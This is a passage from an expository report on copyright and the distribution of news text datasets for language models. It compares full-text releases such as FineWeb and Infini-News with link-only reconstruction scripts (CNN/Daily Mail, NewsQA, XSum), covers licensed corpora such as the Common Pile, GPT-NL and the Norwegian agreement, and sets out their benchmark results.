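Hugging Face has since added FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages. In January 2026 it released more than a trillion tokens of parallel text, made by translating FineWeb2's non-English pages into English with an AI model, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). The right to translate a work also normally belongs to its author, so this release raises a further copyright question.

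Infini-News consists entirely of journalism, with 1,357,027,742 articles from August 2016 to April 2026, or about 1.19 trillion tokens. Its three creators kept duplicates so that users could study how stories spread. One of them, Solovev, also released Fine News, which filters Infini-News by language and quality and removes duplicate texts. The release that Gawronsky used has 219,192,987 English records, less than half the number of English articles in Infini-News.

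Infini-News has more restricted access than FineWeb. Users who want the articles in bulk must state their institution and research purpose and agree to use the collection only for academic research. The terms forbid redistribution and commercial use. A separate search index is open to everyone, and Lazzaroni and colleagues say its public interface returns pointers to articles instead of the articles. But people can also download the index. An index of this type is a compressed form of the text, and software can recover passages from it, so the restriction on bulk downloads may protect the articles less than it appears to.

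The University of Graz's *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* page on Hugging Face invites news outlets to request exclusion from future releases by opening a public discussion and naming their web domain. The creators add new months without changing old ones, so articles they have already released stay available. Researchers who need stable data would want this, but publishers complain about the same permanence in Common Crawl's archive. A publisher that wants its old articles removed would have to send Hugging Face a takedown notice. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Fineweb-2*, the Danish government catalogue entry for FineWeb2, refers readers to an opt-out but does not explain how it works.

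Publishers can also keep new articles out by blocking Common Crawl's crawler, and many seem to have done so. Infini-News has 201.9 million articles from 2022 but 120.3 million from 2025. Lazzaroni and colleagues link the drop to a wave of blocking that began in mid-2023, though they did not check this site by site.

### Licences for text the host doesn't own

FineWeb carries the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the source. The objection to the Apache licence on the *Guardian* dataset also applies here, because Hugging Face did not write the articles and so can't license them.

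FineWeb's licence covers rights in the database as a whole, not the copyright in each item. In the United States, the maker of a compilation can have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of its contents, and European law also protects substantial investment in a database. These are the rights Hugging Face can license. A company that downloads FineWeb still needs each publisher's permission, or a legal defence, to copy the articles in it. Penedo and colleagues also require users to follow Common Crawl's terms, but Common Crawl doesn't own the articles either.

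Lazzaroni and colleagues explain the division more clearly. They release their code under the permissive MIT License and the index metadata under CC BY 4.0, which permits reuse with credit. The articles remain under their publishers' copyright, and users are responsible for complying with the law. But the summary table on the University of Graz page lists the licence only as "CC-BY-4.0". A reader who sees only the table could conclude that commercial use of the articles is allowed, although the terms further down forbid it.

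The hosts reply that they license only their own contribution. That answers the charge that they are giving away other people's rights, but it doesn't establish that they may distribute the articles. A notice that users must obey the law doesn't establish this either.

The University of Graz page for Infini-News relies on "research exceptions recognised in most jurisdictions". Graz is in Austria, so the European directive applies, and its Article 3 doesn't mention offering copies to the public. A national law might allow more, and the access conditions help the creators argue that they are sharing only with researchers. That argument is still weak, because an exception for colleagues on a joint project would not obviously cover strangers at any institution who fill in a form. Hugging Face counted 31,619 downloads in a month, although one user can account for many of those.

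In the United States, a host's natural defence is fair use. It could argue that people download FineWeb to train and study models, not to read the news. The argument is reasonable for a vast, mixed collection but weaker for a clean archive of news articles that publishers could license. Rulings on AI training mostly concern a developer's own copies, so they may not help a host much.

The DMCA also gives Hugging Face less protection for FineWeb than for datasets its users upload, because Hugging Face chose and processed FineWeb's text itself. The company could remove an article promptly after a notice and still face a claim for having published it.

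## The case for publishing links and a reconstruction script

Many creators of news datasets have released only links and explained the choice briefly. *Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) says the data was distributed in a way that "does not violate copyright of the news sources". Maluuba, a Montreal company that built a question-answering dataset from CNN stories, gave "legal reasons" for leaving the stories out. For FakeNewsNet, a collection of real and fake news, the creators cited publishers' copyright and Twitter's privacy policies.

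These statements rest on the argument that the labels belong to the dataset's creator and the text to the newspaper. A file with only labels and links contains nothing that could replace the newspaper's archive, so publishers' complaint about free bulk copies is much weaker against it, at least until somebody runs the script and rebuilds the text. LAION-5B, a dataset of almost six billion image links with captions, divides its material in much the same way.

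Even a publisher's permission may not be enough for a full-text release. According to a notice on Maluuba's project page, CNN had permitted the use of its articles without waiving any rights in them. Maluuba still told users that it couldn't distribute the stories.

### Labels without words

Linguists published labels without text well before they built datasets from web links. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs shared tasks, contests in which every team works on the same problem with the same data. The 2003 task was to find names in news stories and sort them into people, organisations, places and everything else. The English stories came from the Reuters Corpus, a collection of the agency's reports from 1996 and 1997. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder wrote in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* that the data files were available online "except the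 words".

Each line of a complete file holds one word and its tags. Without the words, only the tags remain, and a user with the Reuters Corpus puts the two back together. For the paper's example sentence, the name tags line up like this:

| Line | Published tag | Word from the Reuters Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-ORG (organisation) | U.N. |
| 2 | O (not a name) | official |
| 3 | I-PER (person) | Ekeus |
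| 4 | O | heads |
| 5 | O | for |
| 6 | I-LOC (place) | Baghdad |
| 7 | O | . |

Tags are matched to words by position, so the user's program must split the sentence exactly as the creators did. If it treats the final full stop of "U.N." as a separate item, every later word moves down one position, and "official" gets the tag for a person and "for" gets the tag for a place.

Researchers at the University of Antwerp had marked 35,089 names by hand in the English stories, across about 300,000 words and punctuation marks. This annotation took more work than any other part of the dataset, and the researchers had the right to share it.

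*CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) describes a contest in coreference, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The contest was based on OntoNotes, an annotated text collection distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC). The LDC provides OntoNotes free for research, according to the documentation of DeLFT, a text-labelling library. The public download has "skeleton" files, which contain the annotations but not the words. The software company Explosion warns in *CoNLL 2012 Data* (2022), its tidied re-release, that users must combine the skeletons with a copy of OntoNotes to get real training data. A script looks for the OntoNotes file that matches each skeleton and reports an error if it can't find one.

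PropBank, a related project that labels who did what to whom in a sentence, also publishes skeletons. Its files have the placeholder "WORD" in place of each word, and a script fills in the text from the LDC's releases.

This arrangement works well because the Reuters Corpus and OntoNotes are fixed editions. A user who gets the right edition has the same words as the annotators, even ten years after the contest. The distributor also decides who receives the text and on what terms. But somebody must first license and package the text, which nobody had done for most news on the web. The arrangement also doesn't keep every assembled copy private. For example, Mendeley Data hosts ready-processed files from the 2012 contest as *ontonotes-conll2012*, with a request to cite the original distribution instead.

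### CNN/Daily Mail and the copy that followed

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford wanted to train programs to answer questions about a text, but existing collections had only a few hundred examples. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský et al., 2015) built a larger collection from the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the *Daily Mail* put on their articles. The researchers made each question by removing a name from a bullet point, and the missing name was the answer. This produced almost 1.4 million questions from roughly 93,000 CNN and 220,000 *Daily Mail* articles.

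The publishers had written both the articles and the bullet points that were turned into questions, so even the questions were mostly their text. DeepMind's *rc-data* therefore provides a script and about a gigabyte of metadata, including archived addresses and the positions of words and names. Users run the script to download the pages from the Wayback Machine and generate the questions. Hermann and colleagues also presented the code as a way to repeat their method on other sources, a benefit that a finished text file wouldn't have.

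Some pages may be unavailable when a user runs the script. The script keeps the pages it already has, so the user can try again later or have it generate questions from the incomplete set. Using an incomplete set is convenient but risky, because two laboratories could train on different articles without noticing. For the test set, DeepMind supplies a list of the file names that a complete rebuild should contain, so the user can find missing files by comparing the list with the files on disk.

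Most people soon had no need to run the script themselves, because Kyunghyun Cho, then at New York University, ran it and put the result online. In *DeepMind Q&A Data*, Cho thanked the creators for the script but noted that it's "never fun to spend a few hours generating a dataset". The more serious reasons given on the download page were that the Wayback Machine was unstable and that people in some parts of the world had trouble reaching it. Cho posted the questions, the stories and the raw HTML, but didn't guarantee that the HTML was complete.

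DeepMind sends users to this copy if the script fails, so they can get the articles it left out of its own release in a single download. DeepMind's decision not to host the text did little to keep it out of circulation.

Something similar happened with NarrativeQA, a later, link-only DeepMind dataset of questions about books and film scripts. Cho downloaded the stories with the official script on 20 December 2017 and published them, repeating the argument for full-text release that researchers everywhere need "one copy" on which to evaluate their systems.

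### NewsQA, XSum and Newsroom

People wrote the questions in Maluuba's *NewsQA* from scratch (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016). One group of paid online workers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and wrote questions about what they would like to know. A second group read the article and highlighted the answers. Each question went to an average of 2.73 people in the second group, and a third group settled disagreements. The dataset has 119,633 questions about 12,744 articles.

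The questions weren't CNN's, so Maluuba could publish them in full. It stored the answers as positions in the article, and users have to download the stories and run a program that combines them with Maluuba's data. Microsoft, which later bought Maluuba, states that it doesn't own the stories and refers users to the "DeepMind Q&A Dataset". Each NewsQA record identifies its article by a file name from a package of CNN stories, and the description of that package matches the one Cho posted. If that is the package Maluuba meant, NewsQA's link-only release depends on Cho's full-text release, and if Cho's copy disappeared, users would have to recreate its files from the archived pages to use the NewsQA answers.

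Trischler and colleagues began with the DeepMind script, which returned 90,266 articles. Hermann and colleagues list the same number of CNN articles in their training set. So a second team seems to have recovered the whole set about a year later, although equal counts don't prove that the wording was identical.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata had less material of their own to publish when they introduced XSum, a BBC summarisation test, in 2018. Each reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, so the BBC owns both the summary and the text. They released 226,711 archived addresses, a list that divides the articles into training and test sets, and scripts that download the pages from the Wayback Machine and separate the first sentence from the rest.

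Grusky, Naaman and Artzi released Newsroom in the same year, covering 1.3 million articles from 38 publications. Its summaries are the short descriptions that publishers put in a page's code for search engines and social media. They provided links to the archived pages, a tool to download them, and another to extract the text and summaries. Researchers who accepted the terms could also apply for the finished dataset.

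The argument about separate ownership is therefore stronger for NewsQA than for XSum and Newsroom. NewsQA's main contribution is its human-written questions, which are valuable to other researchers even before they fetch a story. XSum and Newsroom contribute a selection of articles and a method, so a user has no test without the publishers' text.

### FakeNewsNet and ProtestNews

FakeNewsNet combines news articles with the Twitter posts that spread them. Shu and colleagues labelled the stories real or fake using verdicts from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and GossipCop. The public tables give each story's identifier, URL and headline, along with the IDs of the posts that mention it. Users have to download the articles from the websites that published them, then request the posts from Twitter with their own access keys. Parts of the dataset can therefore become unavailable if either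 the publishers or Twitter remove material, and fake news sites are not known for maintaining their archives.

ProtestNews was a 2019 contest to find reports of protests in English-language local news from India and China. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues at Koç University in Istanbul divided it into three tasks and released the data differently for each:

- For the first task, deciding whether an article reports a protest, they shared what a participant needed to recreate the article, including its address and label.
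- For the second, finding the sentences that mention a protest, they shared the addresses, the sentence labels and each sentence's place in the article.
- For the third, marking details such as the place and the organiser, they shared short extracts of the text itself.

The first two tasks needed reconstruction, and the organisers did more to help with it than most. They supplied a Docker image, which packages a program with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on different computers. The program downloaded each page, converted the HTML to text and filled the text into the empty records. It also logged what happened, and the organisers asked participants to send back the logs.

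As far as the organisers knew, rebuilding the data worked for everyone except one participant in Iran, who couldn't reach the news sites. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable because everyone rebuilt the data for the same contest, which gave the pages little time to change, and the organisers were available to answer questions. They don't report how many articles failed. Of the 58 teams that signed up, 12 submitted results, but contests lose entrants for many reasons and the organisers don't attribute the drop to the download.

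### Rebuilding a dataset step by step

Reconstruction scripts differ in detail, but a careful one does the following for each record:

1. **Read the pointer.** The script reads a row of the published file to find out where the text is and which labels belong to it.
2. **Fetch the source.** It requests the page, pauses between requests so as not to overload the server, and tries again after a temporary failure. It saves the raw page so that a second run doesn't have to download it again.
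3. **Extract the text.** It keeps the article and anything else the dataset needs, such as the headline or summary, and discards the rest of the page.
4. **Normalise the text.** It applies fixed rules to spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and accented letters, which can vary between two copies of the same article.
5. **Compare content hashes.** A content hash is a short code computed from a text. The script computes one for the rebuilt article and compares it with the code that the creator published. If the codes match, the two texts are the same for all practical purposes.
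6. **Attach the labels.** It places each label at its stored position, such as the third sentence or characters 115 to 125.
7. **Log failures.** It records which pages were missing, which blocked the request and which had a different hash, so that the user can report exactly what the rebuilt copy contains.

The extraction step can go wrong even when the page hasn't changed, because two programs may end the article in different places or treat captions differently. To prevent this, creators fix the version of each tool. The CNN/Daily Mail script requires version 2.9.1 of libxml2, a library that reads HTML. NewsQA's original program encoded the stories in an unusual way, so the dataset needs Python 2.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2020. Maluuba recommends a Docker set-up that deals with this, but the project's code has been read-only since April 2025, so nobody is likely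 to repair it there when something else breaks.

Even with fixed versions, the reconstructed text still needs a final check. The NarrativeQA creators compared file sizes, which is less strict than comparing hashes. When Cho ran their check, every story was within 3.5 percent of its original size except one, which differed by almost 99 percent. According to the creators' notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the small differences come from how the files encode punctuation.

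Neither file size nor a hash is enough on its own to check a reconstructed article. If a newspaper replaces one name in a story with another of the same length, the file size stays the same and only the hash reveals the change. But the hash also changes if the newspaper adds a single comma, and it doesn't show how much of the text is different. It makes sense to compare hashes first, then measure how much each mismatched text differs in size from the original. A user could then keep articles with small size differences and discard one that is off by 99 percent. To see which words changed, the user would need the original text, which a link-only release leaves out.

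Running a script, unlike opening a plain text file, also requires trusting its author, because the script could do more than download articles. Hugging Face has disabled the data viewer on its *Dataset Card for NewsQA* because showing a preview would require executing arbitrary Python code.

### Four kinds of pointer

How long a script remains useful depends largely on what its pointers refer to.

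| Pointer | What the script requests | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Live address | The current page on the publisher's site | The page disappears (link rot), the publisher edits it (content drift), or the site blocks the script |
| Archived address | A web archive's capture from a stated time | The archive is offline, the user's country blocks it, or it removes the capture |
| WARC file with byte offset and length | One section of a stored crawl file | The operator withdraws the file, or rewrites it so that pages start at different positions |
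| Platform identifier | The post or document with a given number | The author deletes or hides the post, or the platform closes or restricts its data service |

A script that downloads pages from their live addresses leaves publishers the most control. If a newspaper corrects an article, everyone who runs the script afterwards gets the corrected version, and if the newspaper deletes the article, they get nothing. Live addresses are therefore a poor choice for an evaluation set, whose users all need the same text.

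**Archived addresses** give users of CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom stable text, but they also make every user rely on one archive, which is what Cho's complaints about the Wayback Machine concern. The script also has to check the date of each capture it receives. If the requested capture isn't available, the archive may return the nearest one, which could be from before a correction.

**WARC pointers** are the most exact, because the user gets the page as the crawler saved it. A record might give the name of a Common Crawl file, an offset of 1,200,000 and a length of 18,000. The script then requests the 18,000 bytes that begin at that offset. Common Crawl compresses each page separately, so the script can unpack these bytes without downloading the rest of the file, which may be around a gigabyte.

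This precision depends on Common Crawl not changing its files. If Digital Content Next gets its members' articles deleted, pointers to those articles will stop working. Pointers to other pages in the same files could also fail, unless Common Crawl keeps the old positions or publishes a table of new ones.

Platform identifiers suit short posts, and Tweets2011, a research collection from Twitter, uses them. When someone deletes a post, it drops out of later rebuilds even if they don't know the dataset exists, which helps protect their privacy. But a platform can change its prices or rules and cut off access to a whole dataset in one day, including posts whose authors never objected.

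The pointer that best respects a publisher's or author's later decisions is therefore the worst one for repeating an experiment. A dataset creator can reduce this conflict by including more than one pointer, such as a WARC location with the live address as a fallback, and a content hash so the user can check whether the fallback returned the same text. The creator still has to decide which pointer the script tries first.

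### From a CNN address to a question

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, print an example of the CNN/Daily Mail script's output. The record's address leads to a CNN entertainment page dated 10 March 2015 and ends in "feat-star-wars-gay-character". The script downloads the archived capture of this page to the user's computer. Each file in the package of stories that Cho published has a 40-character name computed from the article's address. The name identifies the article, but it can't replace a content hash because it wouldn't change if the text did.

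The script extracts the article and its bullet points from the HTML. The article is about an upcoming *Star Wars* novel with a lesbian character, the first gay figure in the official series. One bullet point is that the characters in the films have gradually become more diverse. A summarisation dataset would need little more processing, since the article is the input and the joined bullet points are the reference summary.

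To make a reading test, the script puts the text in lower case and replaces names with numbered markers. CNN becomes "@entity4" and *Star Wars* becomes "@entity6". It then takes the bullet point and removes the name of the series:

- **Passage:** the article, with markers in place of the names
- **Question:** characters in " @placeholder " movies have gradually become more diverse
- **Answer:** @entity6

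The finished file also contains the address and a key linking the markers to the names. Hermann and colleagues used markers because otherwise a model trained on enough other text about *Star Wars* could fill the gap without using the passage. They also shuffled the numbers each time a program loaded the record, so "@entity6" might stand for something else the next time. They reserved articles from March 2015 for validation, the stage at which developers adjust a model, and articles from April for the final test. This record is therefore a validation item, but test items go through the same steps.

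To insert the markers, the script needs the location of each name and a record of which expressions refer to the same thing. Google's language software produced these annotations before the release, and the metadata include them. Some of them are wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that "the character" in this passage should probably have been linked to the novel's lesbian official, who has a marker of her own. They judged that most of the last 20 percent of questions could not be answered because of such errors in preparing the data. Sharing the annotations at least gives every user the same errors. If each laboratory ran its own software, the errors would differ and the scores would be harder to compare.

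### How one missing character misplaces a label

Labels that rely on positions are accurate only if the rebuilt text matches the original exactly. Maluuba illustrates its NewsQA format with a made-up story that ends "Don't steal them!" The question is what you should not do with someone's magic words, and the answer, "steal them", is stored as characters 115 to 125, counting from zero and excluding the last position.

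The story has two hyphens near the start. Some programs turn them into one long dash, which doesn't change the meaning but makes the text one character shorter. Everything after the dash moves back one place, so characters 115 to 125 read "teal them!" A person would notice this at once, but a program that compares a model's answer with the stored one would mark "steal them" as wrong.

Other errors are harder to spot. One NewsQA record on Hugging Face comes from a CNN report on a series of killings in India. One question is how many children and young women were murdered. The answer is 19, and its label runs from character 294 to 297, which includes the space after the number.

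| Change earlier in the article | Text at characters 294 to 297 |
|---|---|
| None | "19 " |
| One character fewer | "9 v" |
| One character more | " 19" |
| Two line breaks between paragraphs instead of four | "ict" |

If one character is missing earlier in the text, the label covers the 9 from "19" and the first letter of "victims". Software that keeps only the digits would then record 9 as the number of people murdered, which is a plausible figure. One extra character does no harm in this case, because the label has a space at the end and still includes the whole number.

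The last row of the table shows the most likely case in practice. The stored article has four line-break characters between paragraphs, and many programs would reduce these to two. There are two such gaps before the answer, so the label is off by four characters and lands in the middle of "victims". The error grows by two characters with each further paragraph. Labels in the first paragraph remain correct, so someone who checks only the opening lines of a few articles could conclude that the rebuild worked.

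Encoding can also misplace labels, even when the text looks the same. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, a straight apostrophe takes one byte and a curly one takes three. If the dataset's creator counted positions in bytes and the user's program counts characters, each curly apostrophe shifts all later labels by two places.

These mistakes are easy to prevent while the creator still has the original text. NewsQA comes with automated tests that users can run to check the extraction. A creator can also store the words of the answer with their position, so that the script can search nearby if the position is wrong. The script has to choose the nearest match, because a name like Pandher, the businessman in the Indian case, appears in the article many times. Storing the words puts a little of the publisher's text back into the release. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues accepted this for the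 ProtestNews task that labelled individual words, where they shared 405 short extracts and no participant had to rebuild anything. A creator who doesn't want to publish even that much can store a hash of each labelled word instead, which lets the script recognise the word without the file containing it.

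## The case for publishing only text used with permission

A dataset creator who has the copyright owner's permission can publish the text itself, with every label in the right place, instead of a reconstruction script. Nobody has to argue about fair use, and the dataset is less likely to disappear. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, list Books3, the MATH test and GEITje, a Dutch language model, among releases that disappeared after complaints, and point out that nobody can now repeat the work that depended on them.

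Some owners grant a research licence, which lets approved researchers use text that stays closed to everyone else. Others attach an open licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish the work for any purpose. Anyone can also do this with text whose copyright has expired, so most openly licensed datasets include it.

### News under a signed agreement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a long-standing series of contests for search software, and supplies news articles to researchers. NIST's *TREC Washington Post Corpus* (2017) describes a collection of 728,626 articles and blog posts from January 2012 to December 2020. Each record has a title, byline, date, section header and the full text, divided into paragraphs.

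To get the articles, the person responsible for data at the applicant's organisation signs an agreement and sends it to NIST. Every researcher who will use the articles signs another, which the organisation keeps on file. If NIST approves the request, it emails a download address, login and password. It asks applicants to allow seven business days.

NIST also distributes the Reuters collections, including the 1996–97 stories behind the CoNLL-2003 task, under a similar pair of agreements. Researchers can train and test systems on the articles and publish scores and labels, as the CoNLL organisers did, but they can't put the collection online. Infini-News users must also accept terms, but its creators had no licence from the publishers to pass on.

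Text that is identical for every team is worth a week's wait, but the loss of openness is a bigger drawback. A freelance researcher with no organisation to sign the form has no obvious way to apply, and someone who doubts a label in a published paper can't simply look up the article. The *Post* collection also stops in 2020, so it can't be used to test what a model knows about later events.

A research licence can also end. The Language Bank of Finland distributes the archive of STT, the Finnish news agency, but its users' licence to the full text ended on 21 February 2025, according to a reference in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). Creative Commons licences, the most common open licences for writing, by contrast cannot be revoked. An owner can stop offering a work under one, but people who already have the work keep their rights.

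### Three openly licensed collections

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1* and published all of it. They accepted only works that anyone may use, modify and share for any purpose. Works under CC BY qualify, as do those under CC BY-SA, which requires people to release adapted versions under the same licence. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or changes.

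The size is a little misleading because code makes up 4.8 terabytes and patents another terabyte. The rest includes research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, old books and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. After filtering and deduplication, 1.8 terabytes remained for training.

Few of these writers were probably thinking of language models when they chose a licence. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that CC BY covers media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". That seems a fair reading, since people use open licences so that others don't have to ask permission. Giving credit is harder, because a model can't reliably name the documents behind an answer, even if its training dataset names the author of each one.

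Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, holds about two trillion tokens and covers many more languages, with at least ten billion tokens in each of nine. Most of it is in the public domain, including government documents and library scans of books and periodicals. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) started with its German portion of 112 billion tokens and kept only 70 billion after applying stricter licensing and quality rules, then added other collections to reach 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources.

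### How false licence labels get in

A blogger might copy a newspaper's report onto a site whose footer offers everything under CC BY. The blogger had no right to license the report, but a program that reads the footer will classify the report as openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering".

An open-licence marker on a web page is not reliable evidence that the text is openly licensed, even when no one intends to mislead. A page may credit a CC BY photograph while the article beside it has no open licence, and some site owners write "All rights reserved" next to a Creative Commons notice. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open-licence marker, then checked by hand the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text. They could confirm for only 537 of these sites that the licence covered all the text.

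They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and removed wikis full of song lyrics. They rejected some sources altogether, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with unreliable licence information, and YouTube Commons, a ready-made collection of video transcripts.

Other projects have accepted OpenAlex's licence labels and YouTube transcripts. Langlais and colleagues used the labels to select most of the scientific papers in Common Corpus, and YouTube Commons supplies 14.48 billion tokens of the German Commons, nearly three quarters of its web text. Gienapp and colleagues say they trusted the licences they were given without auditing them, because open German text is scarce and established institutions provide most of their sources. This defence is convincing for national libraries and courts, but weaker for video transcripts that another team had rejected.

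Licence labels can also change when someone adapts a dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, gives the example of Tamil Alpaca, a set of training instructions labelled with the GPL-3.0 software licence. The Stanford data it derives from carries a non-commercial licence, so a company that read only the newer label would wrongly think it could use the data commercially.

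Checking every document's licence is safer but can remove a lot of data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found that only 1,431 of its 2,657 training articles had a permissive licence. The author released a model fine-tuned on those articles and kept private the version trained on all of them. Even the released model was built on an earlier one, and the author hadn't checked the licence of each text used to train that earlier model.

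Kandpal and colleagues concede they can't have caught every false label. Permission-based datasets are still in a better position than a general web crawl, because a rights holder who finds a mislabelled article can object to that article but not to most of the collection.

### Old newspapers and very little recent news

The Common Pile has 172,308 news articles, totaling 0.4 gigabytes of its 7.6 terabytes. They come from 20 outlets, including Global Voices, Meduza, SciDev.Net and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. The *Washington Post* collection at NIST is four times as large, and Infini-News has almost 8,000 times as many articles, though it keeps duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the news six times in their main training mixture, but it still made up only 0.04 percent of the tokens.

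News accounts for 47 percent of the tokens in the German Commons, but almost all of it is historical. The largest source covers newspapers from 1671 to 1994, and another runs from the 18th century to the early 20th. Wikinews, where volunteers write current reports, contributes only about 0.01 billion of the 72.67 billion news tokens. The historical text also contains scanning errors, particularly in letters with umlauts. Gienapp and colleagues list both problems and say that adding contemporary text is a priority.

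Commercial publishers are unlikely to release their text under open licences, because a newspaper that put its archive under CC BY would let any competitor resell it. Anyone who wants permission to use a large amount of recent news will usually have to negotiate for it.

### Agreements with publishers in the Netherlands and Norway

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model built on the principle of using text only with permission. The research institute TNO is developing it with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The government provided 13.5 million euros, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The KB, the Dutch national library, supplied text free of copyright and sits on the project's content board.

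TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) later announced that members of the publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia would provide archives from more than 30 national and regional news titles. The news agency ANP also joined. TNO expected the articles to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text in the training data.

Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports the project's claim to be the first in the world with paid agreements covering all the major publishers in one market. However, Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by Paul Keller, says the publishers receive nothing upfront. Contributors share half of the net licence revenue, so their earnings depend on whether anyone buys the model. In June 2026 the model was still in closed testing, with five public-sector customers in a pilot and wider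 availability planned for later in the year.

Keller doubts that the publishers will receive much money. He would replace the right to refuse with a levy on every company that earns revenue from models trained on public information, including companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Rights holders have understandably opposed such proposals, because they would lose that right.

In December 2025 the Norwegian government reached a nationwide agreement with publishers, through the National Library of Norway (2026) and the licensing body Kopinor. The agreement allows Norwegian language models to be trained on press text and released publicly. It covers text up to one year before a model's publication, so each new model can be trained on newer articles. The models' licence allows commercial use, but it forbids deliberately recreating the training material or using the models mainly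 to replace the newspapers' own services. Because of these limits, it doesn't count as open source.

These agreements show that model developers can get permission to use recent news, but TNO and the Norwegian library describe permission to train on the articles, not to offer them for download. Outsiders therefore can't search the articles for errors or leaked test questions, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. NIST's arrangement is more useful to someone who wants to publish a dataset, because other researchers get the text.

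A publisher's permission may not settle questions of journalists' pay or data protection, either. According to Keller, the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the GPT-NL articles will be paid. Articles also contain personal information about the people they mention. CIO Platform's headline quotes a description of GPT-NL as the only language model that complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but *Journalism as Data* advises publishers to examine their own position under that law before they license archives for language models.

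### Whether the models lag

Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training small models of identical design on them. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and was trained on 28 billion tokens. OSCAR, like FineWeb, is text filtered from Common Crawl.

| Training data | Basis for using the text | Average score | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | Open licence or public domain | 37.6 | 33.6 |
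| Common Pile, filtered | Open licence or public domain | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| The Pile | Mixed, much of it unlicensed | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| OSCAR | Unlicensed web text | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| FineWeb | Unlicensed web text | 43.7 | 48.2 |

The Common Pile beat its predecessor and matched OSCAR, but scored 2.9 points below FineWeb. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English and much of its text isn't. The gap with FineWeb was widest on HellaSwag, which tests models on choosing likely endings. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile covers poorly.

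They then trained a larger model, Comma, with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 across 11 tests, while five models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5. Based on these results, *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's blog post introducing the dataset, says that Comma "matches the performance" of such models.

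The claim is fair, but two of the 11 tests were in programming, and the Common Pile is rich in code. On the other nine, Comma averages 58.9, while four of the five models it was compared with score between 59.7 and 59.9. For writing or understanding ordinary prose, then, Comma is about one point behind instead of narrowly ahead.

The models Comma was compared with were also old by the time it appeared. Qwen3 8B, released in April 2025, averaged 71.3 on the same tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues reasonably object that nobody can isolate the effect of licensing when one model was trained on 36 times as many tokens. But Comma was trained on fewer tokens partly because there isn't enough open text. To train a second version on two trillion tokens, they had to use the same mixture twice, which meant repeating some sources as many as 16 times.

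*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It was the best openly licensed model of its size but still trailed the models trained on unlicensed text.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, came closer to the best web datasets by relaxing the permission requirement. Their 211-billion-token mixture combines openly licensed text, a large amount of text written by AI, and government web pages, which they justify partly by fair use. A model trained on it solved 53 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 6 percent for one trained on Comma's data. In a smaller experiment, leaving out the instruction and mathematics material lowered the score from 47 to 3 percent.

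So most of that gain came from the added exercises, many of them AI-generated. The models that generated them have permissive licences, but that doesn't mean their developers had permission to use the training text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded AI-generated text for this reason. MixtureVitae is good evidence that choosing data carefully can make up for having less web text, but weaker evidence that text used strictly with permission is enough.

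GPT-NL has done worse so far. Edwin Rijgersberg, a former project leader, compared its late-2025 scores with those of three general models. At least two of them beat it on each of four Dutch tests, and on factual knowledge it scored barely above guessing. Keller added Apertus-8B to the comparison, a smaller Swiss model whose developers use the open web but remove sites that have opted out, and it won on all four tests.

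Keller concludes that GPT-NL's developers have held it back by refusing text that Article 4 of the European directive would have let them use. He admits that the comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in other ways, and the scores date from before GPT-NL's final training stage. GPT-NL had fewer than 55 billion Dutch tokens, while one web dataset it didn't use has over 150 billion. The project also left out Wikipedia because it feared the share-alike condition might require it to release the model as open source. Wikipedia is openly licensed, so at least this part of the shortfall was due to caution about one licence condition, not a lack of permission.

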